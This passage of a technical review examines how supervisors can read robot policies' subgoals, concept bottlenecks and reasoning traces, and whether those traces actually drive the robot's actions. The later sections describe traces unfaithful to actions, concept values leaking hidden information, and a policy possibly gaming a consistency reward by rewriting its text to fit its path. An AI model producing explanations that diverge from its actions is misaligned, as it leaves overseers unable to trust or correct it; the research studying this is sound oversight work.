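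Krishna and colleagues compared GHOST with a flat version of the same low-level policy on one real robot arm, with 30 trials per task. They also trained a version of GHOST whose high-level policy learned from videos of people as well as from robot data. The table gives the percentage of trials that succeeded.

| Task | Flat policy | GHOST, robot data only | GHOST with human videos |
|---|---|---|---|
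| Put plate on table | 80.0 | 83.3 | 98.3 |
| Put mug on table (no robot demonstrations) | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.3 |
| Fold a onesie (five folds) | 10.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Fold an unfamiliar onesie | 10.0 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| Hammer in the right pin | 16.7 | 50.0 | 70.0 |

On the plate task, targets made almost no difference without the human videos. On the familiar onesie, the flat policy completed the first fold in 90% of trials and all five folds in 10%, so the targets mainly helped with the later steps. Part of GHOST's advantage on long tasks came from a pretrained image encoder in its high-level policy, but even without a pretrained encoder, GHOST clearly beat the flat policy.

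The most useful result for oversight comes from a towel-folding test. The low-level policy had never trained on towels, and the high-level policy had learned about them only from human videos. The robot folded the towel in about 40% of trials. When Krishna and colleagues instead trained the high-level policy on a few robot demonstrations of towel folding and left the low-level policy unchanged, success rose to 90%. Only the high-level policy's targets had changed, which is good evidence that they govern the motion. The improvement also means that bad targets were the main cause of the earlier failures, and a person can see a target by overlaying it on the camera image.

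GHOST divides tasks at the points where the gripper opens or closes, but Krishna and colleagues note that these may not be useful boundaries in pouring, stirring or hammering. A robot stirring a pot keeps its gripper closed throughout, so the display would show only where the spoon ends up, however long the stirring takes.

### Keeping track of the active subgoal

A correct list of subgoals is little use to a supervisor if the display shows the wrong one as active. In *SADP* (Hu and Horii, 2026), the language model GPT-4o first splits the instruction into an ordered list of short commands, which serve as subgoals. At each step, a trained policy generates motion from the active subgoal and estimates whether to continue with it, as a score between 0 and 1. When the score falls below 0.2, the program moves on to the next command.

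To collect demonstrations, Hu and Horii had GPT-4o write a plan for each subgoal and a motion planner carry it out in simulation or on a real arm. They kept 30 successful demonstrations per task. They labeled the last frame of each subgoal 0 and every earlier frame 1, which required no separate annotation.

On six simulated tasks, SADP succeeded in 79.2% of episodes on average. TARAD, a similar policy trained on the same demonstrations without subgoals, succeeded in 77.2%. On three tasks with a real arm, SADP succeeded in 75 of 90 trials and TARAD in 69. These differences are too small to show that the subgoals improved performance, but adding a readable display did not visibly lower the success rate.

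The words did affect how the policy learned. Average success fell to 66.1% when Hu and Horii trained a version whose motion generator did not receive the subgoal, and to 64.4% when they replaced each phrase with its number in the list. The largest drop, from 75.0% to 41.7%, was in a task that involves pushing a block several times. Each push had a different number although the behaviour was the same, whereas similar phrases let the network learn from all the pushes together. Swapping one phrase for another in the finished policy and comparing the motions would test more directly whether the phrases control what the robot does.

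Hu and Horii checked the timing of the switches on held-out demonstrations. The policy switched on the right frame for 79.4% of subgoals and too early for 4.0%. For the other 16.6%, it had not switched by the time the subgoal ended. If live runs resemble these recordings, a supervisor would more often see a step that was already over than one that had not begun. The timing errors also reduced task success in simulation, which rose from 79.2% to 84.4% when a person did the switching by hand.

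In one failed run, the robot had to open a drawer and put an object in it, but the gripper slipped off the handle while pulling. The display still showed opening the drawer as the active subgoal, with a high continuation score, so an onlooker could see which step had stalled. But the score would look the same if the drawer were merely slow to open, and the onlooker would still have to look at the robot to find the cause.

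### Gemini Robotics: thoughts between actions

SADP fixes its list before the robot moves. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team trained a VLA to write its next step as it goes. Before it outputs motion, the VLA writes a short text and adds it to its own input. The text can have two levels. When a humanoid robot was packing objects into a bag, for example, the upper level named the next step, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and the lower level described the movement of the arms, wrists and head. Once the robot had the ball, the next step changed to putting it in the bag. When a water bottle slipped from the right hand and landed near the left one, the next step changed to picking up the bottle with the left hand.

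The upper level is easy to follow, but the lower level can list a dozen small movements at once, which few people could read while also watching the robot. The team found that turning on the written thoughts produced a "sizable" improvement in progress on multi-step tasks. They attribute this to splitting the work into two steps, in which the model first uses what it has learned about language and images to simplify a complex instruction, and then turns the simpler instruction into motion. They also say the thoughts let people predict the robot's next steps, but the improvement in progress doesn't by itself show that the motion follows the text.

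These thoughts were not enough for longer tasks. The team tested eight such tasks, including one with nine distinct steps and several that required a web search. With its thoughts turned on, the VLA reached progress scores of at most 44%. Scores were often near 80% when a larger VLM, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, made the plan and gave the VLA one instruction at a time.

Because the planner's instructions were in words, the team could sort the failures by cause. The total failure rate was 22% with ER 1.5 as the planner and 44.5% with the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for 9 percentage points with ER 1.5 and 25.5 with Flash, ending a step too early or too late for 4 and 6, and the VLA failing to carry out a step for 9 and 13. Most of ER 1.5's advantage therefore came from better planning.

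In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a new model family with the same division of labour. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner, ER 2, that works out the steps, passes them to a VLA and tracks progress until the task is done. ER 2 can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The family includes two VLAs, one of which runs on the robot's own computer.

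The planner now works while the robot moves. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, say that this removes the pauses when earlier robots stopped to plan. ER 2 also judges progress from a video stream, whereas its predecessor used still images to detect success or failure. One test required the model to place each video frame in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%, and ER 2 was right 57.4% of the time. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reports 42.7% for ER 1.6, the April 2026 version. On a second test, which asked when an event occurred, ER 2 had an accuracy of 91.3% and was off by 0.96 seconds on average.

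This is a clear improvement, but a progress bar driven by ER 2 would show the wrong band about four times in ten. An average error of a second is harmless when the robot has put down a plate, but it matters more when the robot must decide when to stop pouring coffee, which is Hansen and Xu's example. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

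### A correct sentence and an impossible picture

Ai and colleagues added pictures because a sentence can be correct and still leave out what matters. "Open the fridge door", for example, doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. A supervisor who reads it when the fridge should be opened has no reason to object, even if the gripper is about to grasp the handle too near the end and slip off. In the failed drawer run, too, the display showed the right step but the grip did not hold. Sentences are good for catching a step in the wrong order, such as closing the microwave while the bread is on the counter. To catch a bad grasp, a supervisor can check a wrist-camera picture or a gripper target.

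A picture can fail in the opposite way, by showing in detail a state that the robot cannot reach. Suppose the loaf is too wide for the microwave. An image model asked for the result of "put the bread in the microwave" might draw the loaf inside, slightly smaller than it really is. The picture would look right to anyone who hadn't measured the loaf. The VLA cannot signal that the goal is unreachable, so it would still output its 50 commands, and the robot would probably push the loaf against the frame. After four seconds the image model would draw a new picture from the new camera images, perhaps with the same mistake.

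Ai and colleagues describe no training that would teach the image model to reject such a request. In the robot recordings and the videos of people, every target frame showed a state that a robot or a person had reached. The public image-editing and video datasets they mixed in were meant to preserve the model's general knowledge. To prepare the VLA for imperfect pictures, they included many generated ones in its training, paired with the motions from the original recordings. This should make the robot behave more sensibly when a picture is slightly wrong. But the robot may also learn to follow pictures less closely, which would make them a less exact guide to what it will do.

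Gripper targets are easier to check. A standard calculation, inverse kinematics, finds joint angles that would put the gripper at a given position. If no such angles exist, a program can reject the target before the arm moves. The target for the wide loaf would pass this check, because the gripper fits through the microwave door even though the bread does not.

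## Choosing a skill through named concepts and a decision tree

A subgoal shows a supervisor what the robot is about to do, but not why. Atomic Policy also shows the reason, because it first estimates facts about the scene and then plans from them using hand-written rules. A concept bottleneck model has two similar steps but learns both from data.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept is a named property of the scene, such as "bread inside microwave", to which a model assigns a value. In a concept bottleneck model, a network g turns the input x into a list of concept values ĉ, and a second function f turns those values into the output:

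ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The function f never receives x. For a robot, x would be a camera image and ŷ the next skill.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea outside robotics. One model graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified bird species from 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The best bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on the x-rays but less accurate on the birds, where the best one was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

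The bottleneck also lets a person correct the model. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted x-ray concepts with the values radiologists had given, the average error fell from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Corrections can fail if the model's two halves are trained together instead of separately, because the final answer then also shapes the concept values. In one jointly trained model, Koh and colleagues gave concept errors only a hundredth of the weight of errors in the final grade. Putting in the true concept values made that model's grades slightly worse, because its own concept values no longer matched their names well.

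### When a value carries more than its name

Concept leakage occurs when concept values carry information beyond what the concepts' names describe. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) produced an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a network to detect two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on pictures that contained no 4s or 5s. A second network used only the first network's two outputs to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every picture, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

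This happens because the first network outputs probabilities. Each probability depends on how far the picture lies from the network's boundary between, say, 4s and everything else. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might score 0.03 where a 0 scores 0.001. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the difference between them helps identify the digit.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define the amount of leakage as

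I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the right answer, c the yes-or-no concept values, ĉ the graded values between 0 and 1, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. Leakage is how much the graded values reduce uncertainty about the answer once the yes-or-no values are known.

In the bread task, when the microwave is open with bread inside, the robot should close the door if the bread is cold and take the bread out if it is hot. If a model has concepts for the door and the bread's position but not for its temperature, the yes-or-no values leave one bit of uncertainty about what to do. Suppose that "bread inside microwave" scores about 0.7 for cold bread and 0.9 for hot bread, perhaps because hot bread looks darker. A rule with a cut-off at 0.8 would choose correctly both times, and the leakage would be one bit. A supervisor would see a high value for a true fact and have no reason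 to suspect that it also encoded temperature. If the value for cold bread were too low and the supervisor corrected it to 1, the robot would take the bread out unheated.

Leakage therefore weakens the first premise of the argument for readable steps more than the second. The concept values still determine the choice of skill, but a person can no longer tell from the concepts' names what the values mean.

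In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) identify four causes of leakage. One is an incomplete list of concepts, as in this example. When they removed important concepts from the lists, leakage rose in 14 of 15 kinds of model. The other causes are graded values where yes or no would do, too little weight during training on getting the concepts right, and a final rule too simple for the task.

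The most direct remedy is to round every value to yes or no before it reaches the final rule. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on data whose concepts held no information about the answer, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. But a robot with no concept for temperature would then have to guess whether to close the door. Rounding may not stop all leakage either, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a lot about a picture. They also tried giving the model spare, unnamed values to hold the missing information, but the named ones still leaked.

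Ragkousis and Parbhoo use a decision tree to show where leakage occurs. They first fit a tree to yes-or-no values, then let graded values extend its branches where this improves the prediction. The added tests show which decisions depend on leaked information.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be inaccurate. He proposes allowing leakage but training the model to perform well after a person has corrected every concept.

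A supervisor will rarely correct every concept, though. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained bird classifiers in this way, with 50 concepts each and an unnamed side channel, and then corrected the concepts one at a time in random orders. In 91.2% of these orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a training penalty for harmful corrections reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, but a person who fixes one wrong value cannot assume that the result will improve.

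### How ConceptTree chooses a skill

ConceptTree applies a concept bottleneck to a real robot arm. It chooses from a fixed list of skills, and a separately trained controller carries out each one. The arm then returns to a standard position so it does not block the camera.

To get the concepts, Wen and colleagues gave a language model the task description, the skills and the correct order of steps, and asked it for yes-or-no properties visible in a single image. They then removed ambiguous, redundant or irrelevant proposals by hand. This left 11 concepts for the bread task, including "microwave door open" and "bread on plate", and 21 for a coffee-making task.

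Wen and colleagues then used a VLM, GPT-5.1, to label images from five demonstrations of each task. They kept 50 images from the start of each skill, had the model label the first, and copied its labels to the other 49. For the seven-step bread task, the model labelled only 35 images itself. They told it to answer 1 if a concept was clearly true in the image and 0 if it was false or uncertain. So while the bread is heating behind a closed door, the correct label for "bread inside microwave" is 0 unless the camera can see through the door. A supervisor who didn't know this rule could mistake a correct label for an error.

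A small model learns to reproduce the labels. A pretrained image network, which stays unchanged, converts the image into 512 numbers, h. For each concept k, the model computes a weighted sum of these numbers, zₖ = wₖ · h, and then

cₖ = σ(pₖzₖ + qₖ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The function σ, called a sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w, p and q to minimise a combination of two losses:

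L = L_concept + λ L_skill

L_concept = −Σ [yₖ log cₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − cₖ)]

L_skill = −Σ log P(a* | c)

L_concept adds up the errors over all images and concepts, where yₖ is the VLM's label. If the label is 1, a value of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a value of 0.1 adds 2.3. In L_skill, a* is the skill in the demonstration, and P is the probability that a simple linear classifier gives it from the concept values. Training includes this classifier to make the concept values more useful for choosing skills, but this also encourages leakage. The finished system does not use the classifier.

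Finally, a standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the concept values and the demonstrated skills. Each test in the tree compares one concept with a learned threshold τ:

cₖ ≤ τ

The answer to each test determines which branch to follow, and each path ends in the name of a skill. Wen and colleagues capped the depth at seven tests, and the average path in the bread task has 3.8. The VLM is not used after training.

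The tree can also receive the concept values from the previous decision, which Wen and colleagues call history. The bread task needs history because even perfect yes-or-no values would not distinguish the third step from the sixth, or the fourth from the fifth. Without it, any fixed rule would make a mistake by the fifth step. One step of history is enough to distinguish both pairs. For example, when the door is closed, the robot has yet to set the switch if the door was open at the previous decision, and has already set it if the door was closed then.

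### Results on four tasks

Wen and colleagues measured how far a policy got before its first wrong choice of skill. If an episode has T decisions and the first m are correct, the completion rate is m/T. A policy that makes its first mistake on the fifth of the seven bread decisions scores 4/7, or 57%, even if it gets the last two right.

The experiments compared ConceptTree with a VLM that chose skills directly and with three other concept-based methods. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one of these, Label-free CBM, which uses a pretrained model called CLIP to measure the similarity between an image and a phrase, and gets its concept values from that similarity. VLG-CBM gets its labels from a vision-language model and uses a linear rule. The third method applies a linear rule to ConceptTree's concept values, computing a weighted sum for each skill and choosing the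 skill with the highest sum. The table shows average completion rates over five training runs, in percent. Every row except the last shows results with history.

| Method | Fruits and snacks (9 steps) | Bread (7 steps) | Cola (9 steps) | Coffee (11 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM chooses directly | 43.1 | 68.0 | 19.6 | 5.5 |
| Label-free CBM | 34.4 | 11.7 | 35.8 | 13.5 |
| VLG-CBM | 56.4 | 28.9 | 24.7 | 17.1 |
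| Linear rule, same concepts | 100.0 | 79.7 | 87.3 | 18.2 |
| ConceptTree | 94.9 | 84.6 | 95.1 | 37.1 |
| ConceptTree without history | 95.6 | 35.7 | 78.4 | 22.6 |

When a policy chose the wrong skill, the experimenters recorded the error and had the robot carry out the right one so that they could observe later decisions. Because of these corrections, and because the measure excludes failures of motion, a completion rate of 84.6% does not mean that the robot heated the bread in 84.6% of attempts. Wen and colleagues put the success rate of individual skills at over 90%. If each skill succeeded exactly 90% of the time and failures were independent, a robot that always chose the right skill would finish all seven steps of the bread task only 48% of the time.

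The scoring also accepts only one order of steps. In the fruits and snacks task, the robot must put a mango, a lemon and an orange in the fridge, in that order. A policy that opened the fridge and moved the lemon first would score 1/9, although the fridge would end up with the same contents. The trained methods could learn the order from demonstrations. This may explain some of their advantage over the VLM, which chose skills from a description of the task.

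The comparison with the linear rule is fairer because both methods use the same concept values. The tree's lead is clearest on the cola task. On the bread task, the lead is about as large as the variation between training runs, and on fruits and snacks the linear rule does better. But the tree's explanations are shorter. A supervisor would follow about four tests in the bread task, while the linear rule uses about 19 weights for each skill.

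On the coffee task, ConceptTree got about four of eleven choices right before its first error. Its results had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across training runs, and each method had only five test episodes. Wen and colleagues got much better results on recorded data with deeper trees and a higher weight, λ, on the skill loss. With trees of up to ten tests, raising λ from 0 to 1 increased coffee completion from 44.0% to 80.4%. The same change lowered the best result on the cola task from 90.0% to 75.1%.

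The improvement on coffee may partly be leakage. None of the 21 coffee concepts records whether the pouring kettle has been filled, though this is one of the steps. A stronger skill loss rewards encoding this missing information in the existing concepts. The loss might also have helped legitimately by separating concept values that were close together. Wen and colleagues warn that too much weight on it can "over-distort the concept space". They did not test for leakage or report how often the concept values were correct.

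The size of the coffee tree is another reason for suspicion. It contains 55 tests on average, but ten would be enough to tell the eleven steps apart if each step always produced the same yes-or-no values. The extra tests must respond to variation between episodes or to finer differences in the values, and those differences could be noise or leaked information. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's method could help settle the question, since the yes-or-no labels already exist.

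### Correcting one value

Wen and colleagues work through one mistake from the bread task. The microwave is open and the bread is inside, so the robot should close the door. But the value for "bread inside microwave" is 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree follows the branch for bread that is not inside and chooses "open the microwave". When the researchers set the value to 1 and change nothing else, the tree follows the other branch and chooses "close the microwave".

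If the screen in this example showed only the skill name, "open the microwave", a supervisor could see that the choice was wrong but not why. The path through the tree traces the error to one concept, and the camera image confirms that the robot misjudged the scene and gave that concept too low a value.

The tree treats 0.555 as a no, although most people would read it as a weak yes, because its thresholds are the values that best separated the skills in training. In another of Wen and colleagues' examples, the threshold for "cabinet door open" is 0.29. A display would have to show each threshold next to the value, or just show which branch the tree took. The tree also chose to open a microwave that was already open, a mistake that a check of preconditions would have prevented.

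Wen and colleagues find the concept value to correct by starting from the right skill. Of the tree paths leading to that skill, they choose the one that follows the mistaken path the longest, and pick the concept where the two split. This saves the supervisor from searching through every concept, but the supervisor must already know the right skill, and could then simply order the robot to use it. The benefit of going through the concepts is that it helps diagnose the mistake, but the diagnosis can be wrong because the method picks out a concept whether or not its value is wrong. If the robot has judged the scene correctly and the tree is at fault, the supervisor would have to enter a false value to get the right skill. Editing a value also leaves the model unchanged, so a similar image would cause the same mistake again.

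The only evidence that such corrections work is four successful examples, one for each task. Wen and colleagues do not say how many other mistakes they tried to correct, and nobody outside the team used the system. Work in other fields suggests fuller tests. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports adding one correct concept to every test image from the 20 classes that an image classifier most often got wrong. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset. In *Prism* (2026), replacing a Go-playing program's current concept with another changed its move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. The Go test measures whether changing a concept changes the move, not whether the new move is correct. Both tests could be run on ConceptTree's recorded images without moving the robot.

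The fixed lists of concepts and skills are another limit. If the bread gets stuck on the edge of the microwave, no concept describes the problem, and the tree still has to choose one of its five skills, none of which is to stop or ask for help. Retraining the concept layer and the tree takes under two minutes per task, but a new situation would first need new concepts, labels and demonstrations.

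### SkillTree: exact readings and unnamed skills

*SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already used a decision tree to choose robot skills, though only in simulation. The tree tests the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects around it. Each branch ends in a number that identifies one of 8 or 16 learned skills.

A network learns the skills by sorting ten-step segments of recorded motion into a fixed number of types, much as AutoCGP does. A "soft" decision tree, whose tests give probabilities instead of definite answers, then learns by trial and reward which skill to use in each situation. An ordinary decision tree learns to copy the soft tree's choices and becomes the high-level policy.

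In a simulated kitchen, the robot had to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and switch on a light. The final tree, with 64 endpoints, completed 3.25 of these four subtasks on average. A neural network choosing among learned skills of the same kind completed 2.97, but the tree had the advantage of learning only from runs that had completed at least two subtasks. Without the copying step or this filter, the soft tree completed 2.90, so using a tree seems to have lowered performance only slightly here.

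Another version of the tree, with at most three tests on any path, still completed 3.03 subtasks. It would fit on a card, but a supervisor would learn little from reading it. One test checks whether a certain object coordinate is at most −1.29, and the tree's output is a skill number. To find out what the numbers meant, the SkillTree team ran each skill on its own and recorded which subtasks it completed. Some skills completed several, so even a supervisor with this record might not know what the robot was about to do.

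The kind of leakage described above does not arise in SkillTree's tests because the tree uses measurements, such as joint angles and object positions, whose meaning training cannot change. The simulator supplies these exactly. A real robot would have to estimate object positions from camera images, and the SkillTree team acknowledges that its tree is poorly suited to images.

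## Whether a robot's stated reasoning drives its actions

In ConceptTree, the robot picks its next skill by following a path through the tree, so a person can read the path to see how the robot chose that skill. When a policy writes out its thoughts, as Gemini Robotics 1.5 does, those thoughts may not fully explain its motion, because the camera image can also affect the motion directly.

Researchers call these written thoughts a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. Like any displayed step, a trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance. A trace can have either property without the other. Learning to write traces may teach a policy to pick out the right objects, so that it acts better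 regardless of what it writes. A robot that follows its trace exactly will fail whenever the trace is wrong. A supervisor therefore can't tell from a higher success rate whether to believe the trace.

### Control and agreement

Faithfulness has a strict sense and a weaker one. In the strict, mechanistic sense, overwriting the trace must change the action to match. Foutter and colleagues define this for a driving policy whose trace has three parts: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a named manoeuvre (z₃), such as "yield" or "turn right". Ideally, each part depends only on the one before it:

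P(z, a | o) = P(z₁ | o) × P(z₂ | z₁) × P(z₃ | z₂) × P(a | z₃)

If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car should turn right, whatever the camera image shows.

A robot arm could hardly meet this definition in full. The last factor omits the observation o, so the arm would have to shut a microwave door from the words "close the microwave" without seeing the door. Any practical policy also needs the image at that point, so mechanistic faithfulness is a matter of degree.

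The weaker, behavioural sense requires only that the scene, the trace and the action agree. An observer can check this from recordings. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs: image and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and justification and path. A trace passes only if all five pairs agree.

Agreement is necessary because a real chain of reasoning would produce it. If the justification came from the description, a description of an empty road would not lead to braking for a cyclist. If the path came from the manoeuvre, "yield" would not lead to speeding up. A mismatch shows that the chain has broken somewhere. (This assumes that the words work for the policy as they do for a reader. A car that always turned left after writing "turn right" would be under the control of its trace and still fail the check.)

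Agreement between a robot's stated reasoning and its action does not show that the reasoning drove the action, because the policy can produce each separately from the same image. It can even choose the action first and then generate a justification to fit.

### Better traces and better driving

Foutter and colleagues first looked at whether traces and driving improve together. Using 200 recorded scenes, they compared versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, from before and after a round of reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' traces differed and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then compared each version's predicted path with the car's actual path.

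The quality of the reasoning trace was only weakly related to the quality of the steering. The later version's steering improved most reliably when its trace was also better, but its paths often improved when both versions' traces were equally wrong, and sometimes when the earlier version's trace was better. Part of the improvement must have come from something other than the text.

They then trained a different driving policy for agreement directly. Their critic, Pinocchio, is a VLM with 4 billion parameters that looks at one of the five pairs at a time and outputs a probability c that the two match. It learned from labels by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the pair. On held-out examples, Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87%. During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward was

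−(path error) + Σ log c

summed over the five pairs, plus a reward for keeping to the format. The logarithm makes one glaring mismatch expensive: a pair with c = 0.1 costs 2.3, and a pair with c = 0.9 costs only 0.1.

The table shows results on about 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. Path error is the average distance from the path a human driver took.

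| Training | Path error | All five pairs agree (%) | Justification matches path (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 27.7 | 43.2 |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4 | 59.1 |
| Reward from a VLM comparing traces with expert ones | 4.28 | 57.5 | 64.8 |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 | 71.1 |

Pinocchio made the traces much more consistent with the paths than a reward for accurate paths alone did, but the path error was about 4% higher. Part of the gain may reflect how Gemini in particular judges consistency, since it supplied both the training labels and the final scores. A policy can also earn the reward by changing either the path to fit the text or the text to fit the path. Changing the text gives a supervisor a neater explanation but no more control. Foutter and colleagues did not test which had happened by overwriting traces in the finished policy.

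Foutter and colleagues' test with added hazards suggests that the image still influenced the path directly, without going through the trace. They edited 66 scenes to include dangers such as a fire or a falling cyclist, and Gemini judged the responses. The Pinocchio-trained policy's path was appropriate to the danger in 31.8% of scenes, but its trace was appropriate in only 18.2%. In at least one scene in eight, then, the path accounted for a danger that the trace had not properly addressed. Path and trace were both appropriate and correctly connected in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to five scenes instead of three. All of these tests used predicted paths that no real or simulated car drove.

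### Overwriting the trace

To test the mechanistic sense, researchers can use the test for control from the first section and change the trace. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, ran this test on a driving model from the car maker Li Auto. In one task, the model had to navigate underground car parks, given instructions such as "exit parking". It wrote a trace about signs and arrows, then gave a decision such as "turn right".

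Lin and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning trace for every test image with the same text, which described an exit sign on the right and concluded that the car should turn right. The model's F1 score, a measure of correct decisions that penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. In a second test, they kept the model's own trace but reversed its direction words, so that "turn left" became "turn right". The score fell to 16.80%.

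Lin and colleagues conclude that the model follows the reasoning in the trace rather than just matching words. The second test doesn't establish this, because the reversed words include the trace's last line, which already states the decision. A model that ignored the reasoning and copied the last line would have failed in the same way. Either way, the text determined the decision even when the image conflicted with it.

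The trace had much less effect when the task was to produce a path. A version of the model trained to drive up to a target, such as a parked car, wrote a trace and then output five points for the car to pass through. With a wrong trace, its average error rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. Lin and colleagues also measured how much the trace raised the log-probability of the correct output, compared with blank text of the same length, and found an average increase of 1.81 for turning decisions and 0.09 for paths. If these are natural logarithms, the trace made the correct turn about six times as probable and the correct path about 1.1 times as probable. A path depends on distances, which the camera shows but the text mostly omits.

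The near-total collapse in the car-park test and the loose link that Foutter and colleagues found in Alpamayo can both be true, because a trace can influence an action without being its only cause. The two studies also measured different things. Lin and colleagues changed only the text, which tests whether the text has an effect. Foutter and colleagues compared two trained networks, and reinforcement learning can improve a network's paths with or without improving its text.

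*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also supports this reading, because it changed only Alpamayo's own reasoning text. The study left the driving model's network untouched and added a second model, TRUST, which estimates the chance that the finished trace will be correct as Alpamayo writes it. When that chance is low, TRUST shifts the choice of the next word towards options that raise it. The share of correct traces, as judged by another VLM, rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the share with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. In one example, the car was turning left, but Alpamayo planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the trace was corrected to refer to the yellow left-turn arrow, Alpamayo's predicted path slowed towards a stop.

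### The same intervention on a robot arm

The driving results may not hold for manipulation, where the policy has to grasp objects rather than choose a lane. Two 2026 simulation studies overwrote the reasoning traces of the same manipulation policy, DeepThinkVLA, and at first their results seem to conflict. Before each chunk of ten motor commands, DeepThinkVLA processes two camera images and writes a new trace, a few sentences about the scene and the next movement.

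In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) used ten tasks that share one table and one set of objects, so the robot can identify the task only from language. They swapped the wrong object into each instruction, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". When DeepThinkVLA wrote its reasoning traces from the wrong instruction, its success rate fell from 97.3% to 11.5%. They then kept the wrong instruction but inserted the traces the policy would have written from the right one. The success rate rose to 59.3%, with improvement on all ten tasks.

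When the policy received a wrong instruction and a correct trace, the correct goal could reach the motors only through the trace, so the trace must affect the motion. But the correct trace recovered only 47.8 of the 85.8 percentage points lost. That left a shortfall of 38 points, while Trinh and colleagues had predicted 5 to 15 before the experiment. The wrong instruction was still in the policy's input and probably pushed the motion toward the wrong goal. The recovery also combines the effects of removing a wrong trace and adding a correct one, and no test separated them by pairing the wrong instruction with an empty trace.

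Karnik and colleagues kept the instruction correct and repaired mistakes in the robot's reasoning traces. TRUST raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether it was holding the object from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of its chosen next actions from 68.8% to 85.9%. The success rate over 1,509 episodes did not improve, going from 78.86% to 78.26%, even though these statements seem to be the ones that matter for a grasp. With the repaired traces, 68 failures became successes and 77 successes became failures.

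They also replaced the traces outright in 100 episodes. The robot succeeded 86% of the time with the policy's own traces, 89% with correct ones, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no trace at all. When they reversed the stated action, so that "grasp" became "release", success was again 91%. With so few episodes, differences of up to about ten points could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the robot acted on the meaning of the traces.

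Replacing or removing the text did change the gripper command in 19% to 27% of the affected chunks, but gibberish changed it about as often as text with the action reversed. A change in motion is therefore weak evidence that a person can control the robot through the text, since unfamiliar input alone can change the motion. To steer the robot, a person needs the motion to change in the direction that the new words describe.

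Karnik and colleagues tested whether the gripper moved as the robot's reasoning stated. About 81% of DeepThinkVLA's traces stated an intention to grasp or release. In the following ten commands, the fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and stayed within 2 millimetres of their position in 76.1%. Many of the motionless cases may not contradict the stated intention, because the arm can take longer than ten commands to reach a bowl before grasping it. But when the fingers did move, they went the stated way only 37.5% of the time, so a supervisor would have predicted their direction better by assuming the opposite of what the trace stated.

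The two studies are consistent if DeepThinkVLA uses its trace mainly to identify which object the task involves. A correct trace supplies that information when the instruction is wrong but adds little when the instruction is right, and the policy seems to get the gripper's state from its camera images. Changing "stove" to "bowl" in the trace might then redirect the arm, while changing "holding the bread" to "not holding the bread" would probably have no effect. Researchers have to examine the network's activations to find out what moves the gripper.

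### Stopping the trace early

Another way to test a trace is to cut it short. Embodied chain-of-thought, or ECoT, is a method in which a VLA writes a fixed series of items before each action, including a plan, the current subtask, the next movement and the visible objects. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, forced such a policy to act after only the first i items and compared the result with its normal action:

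AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

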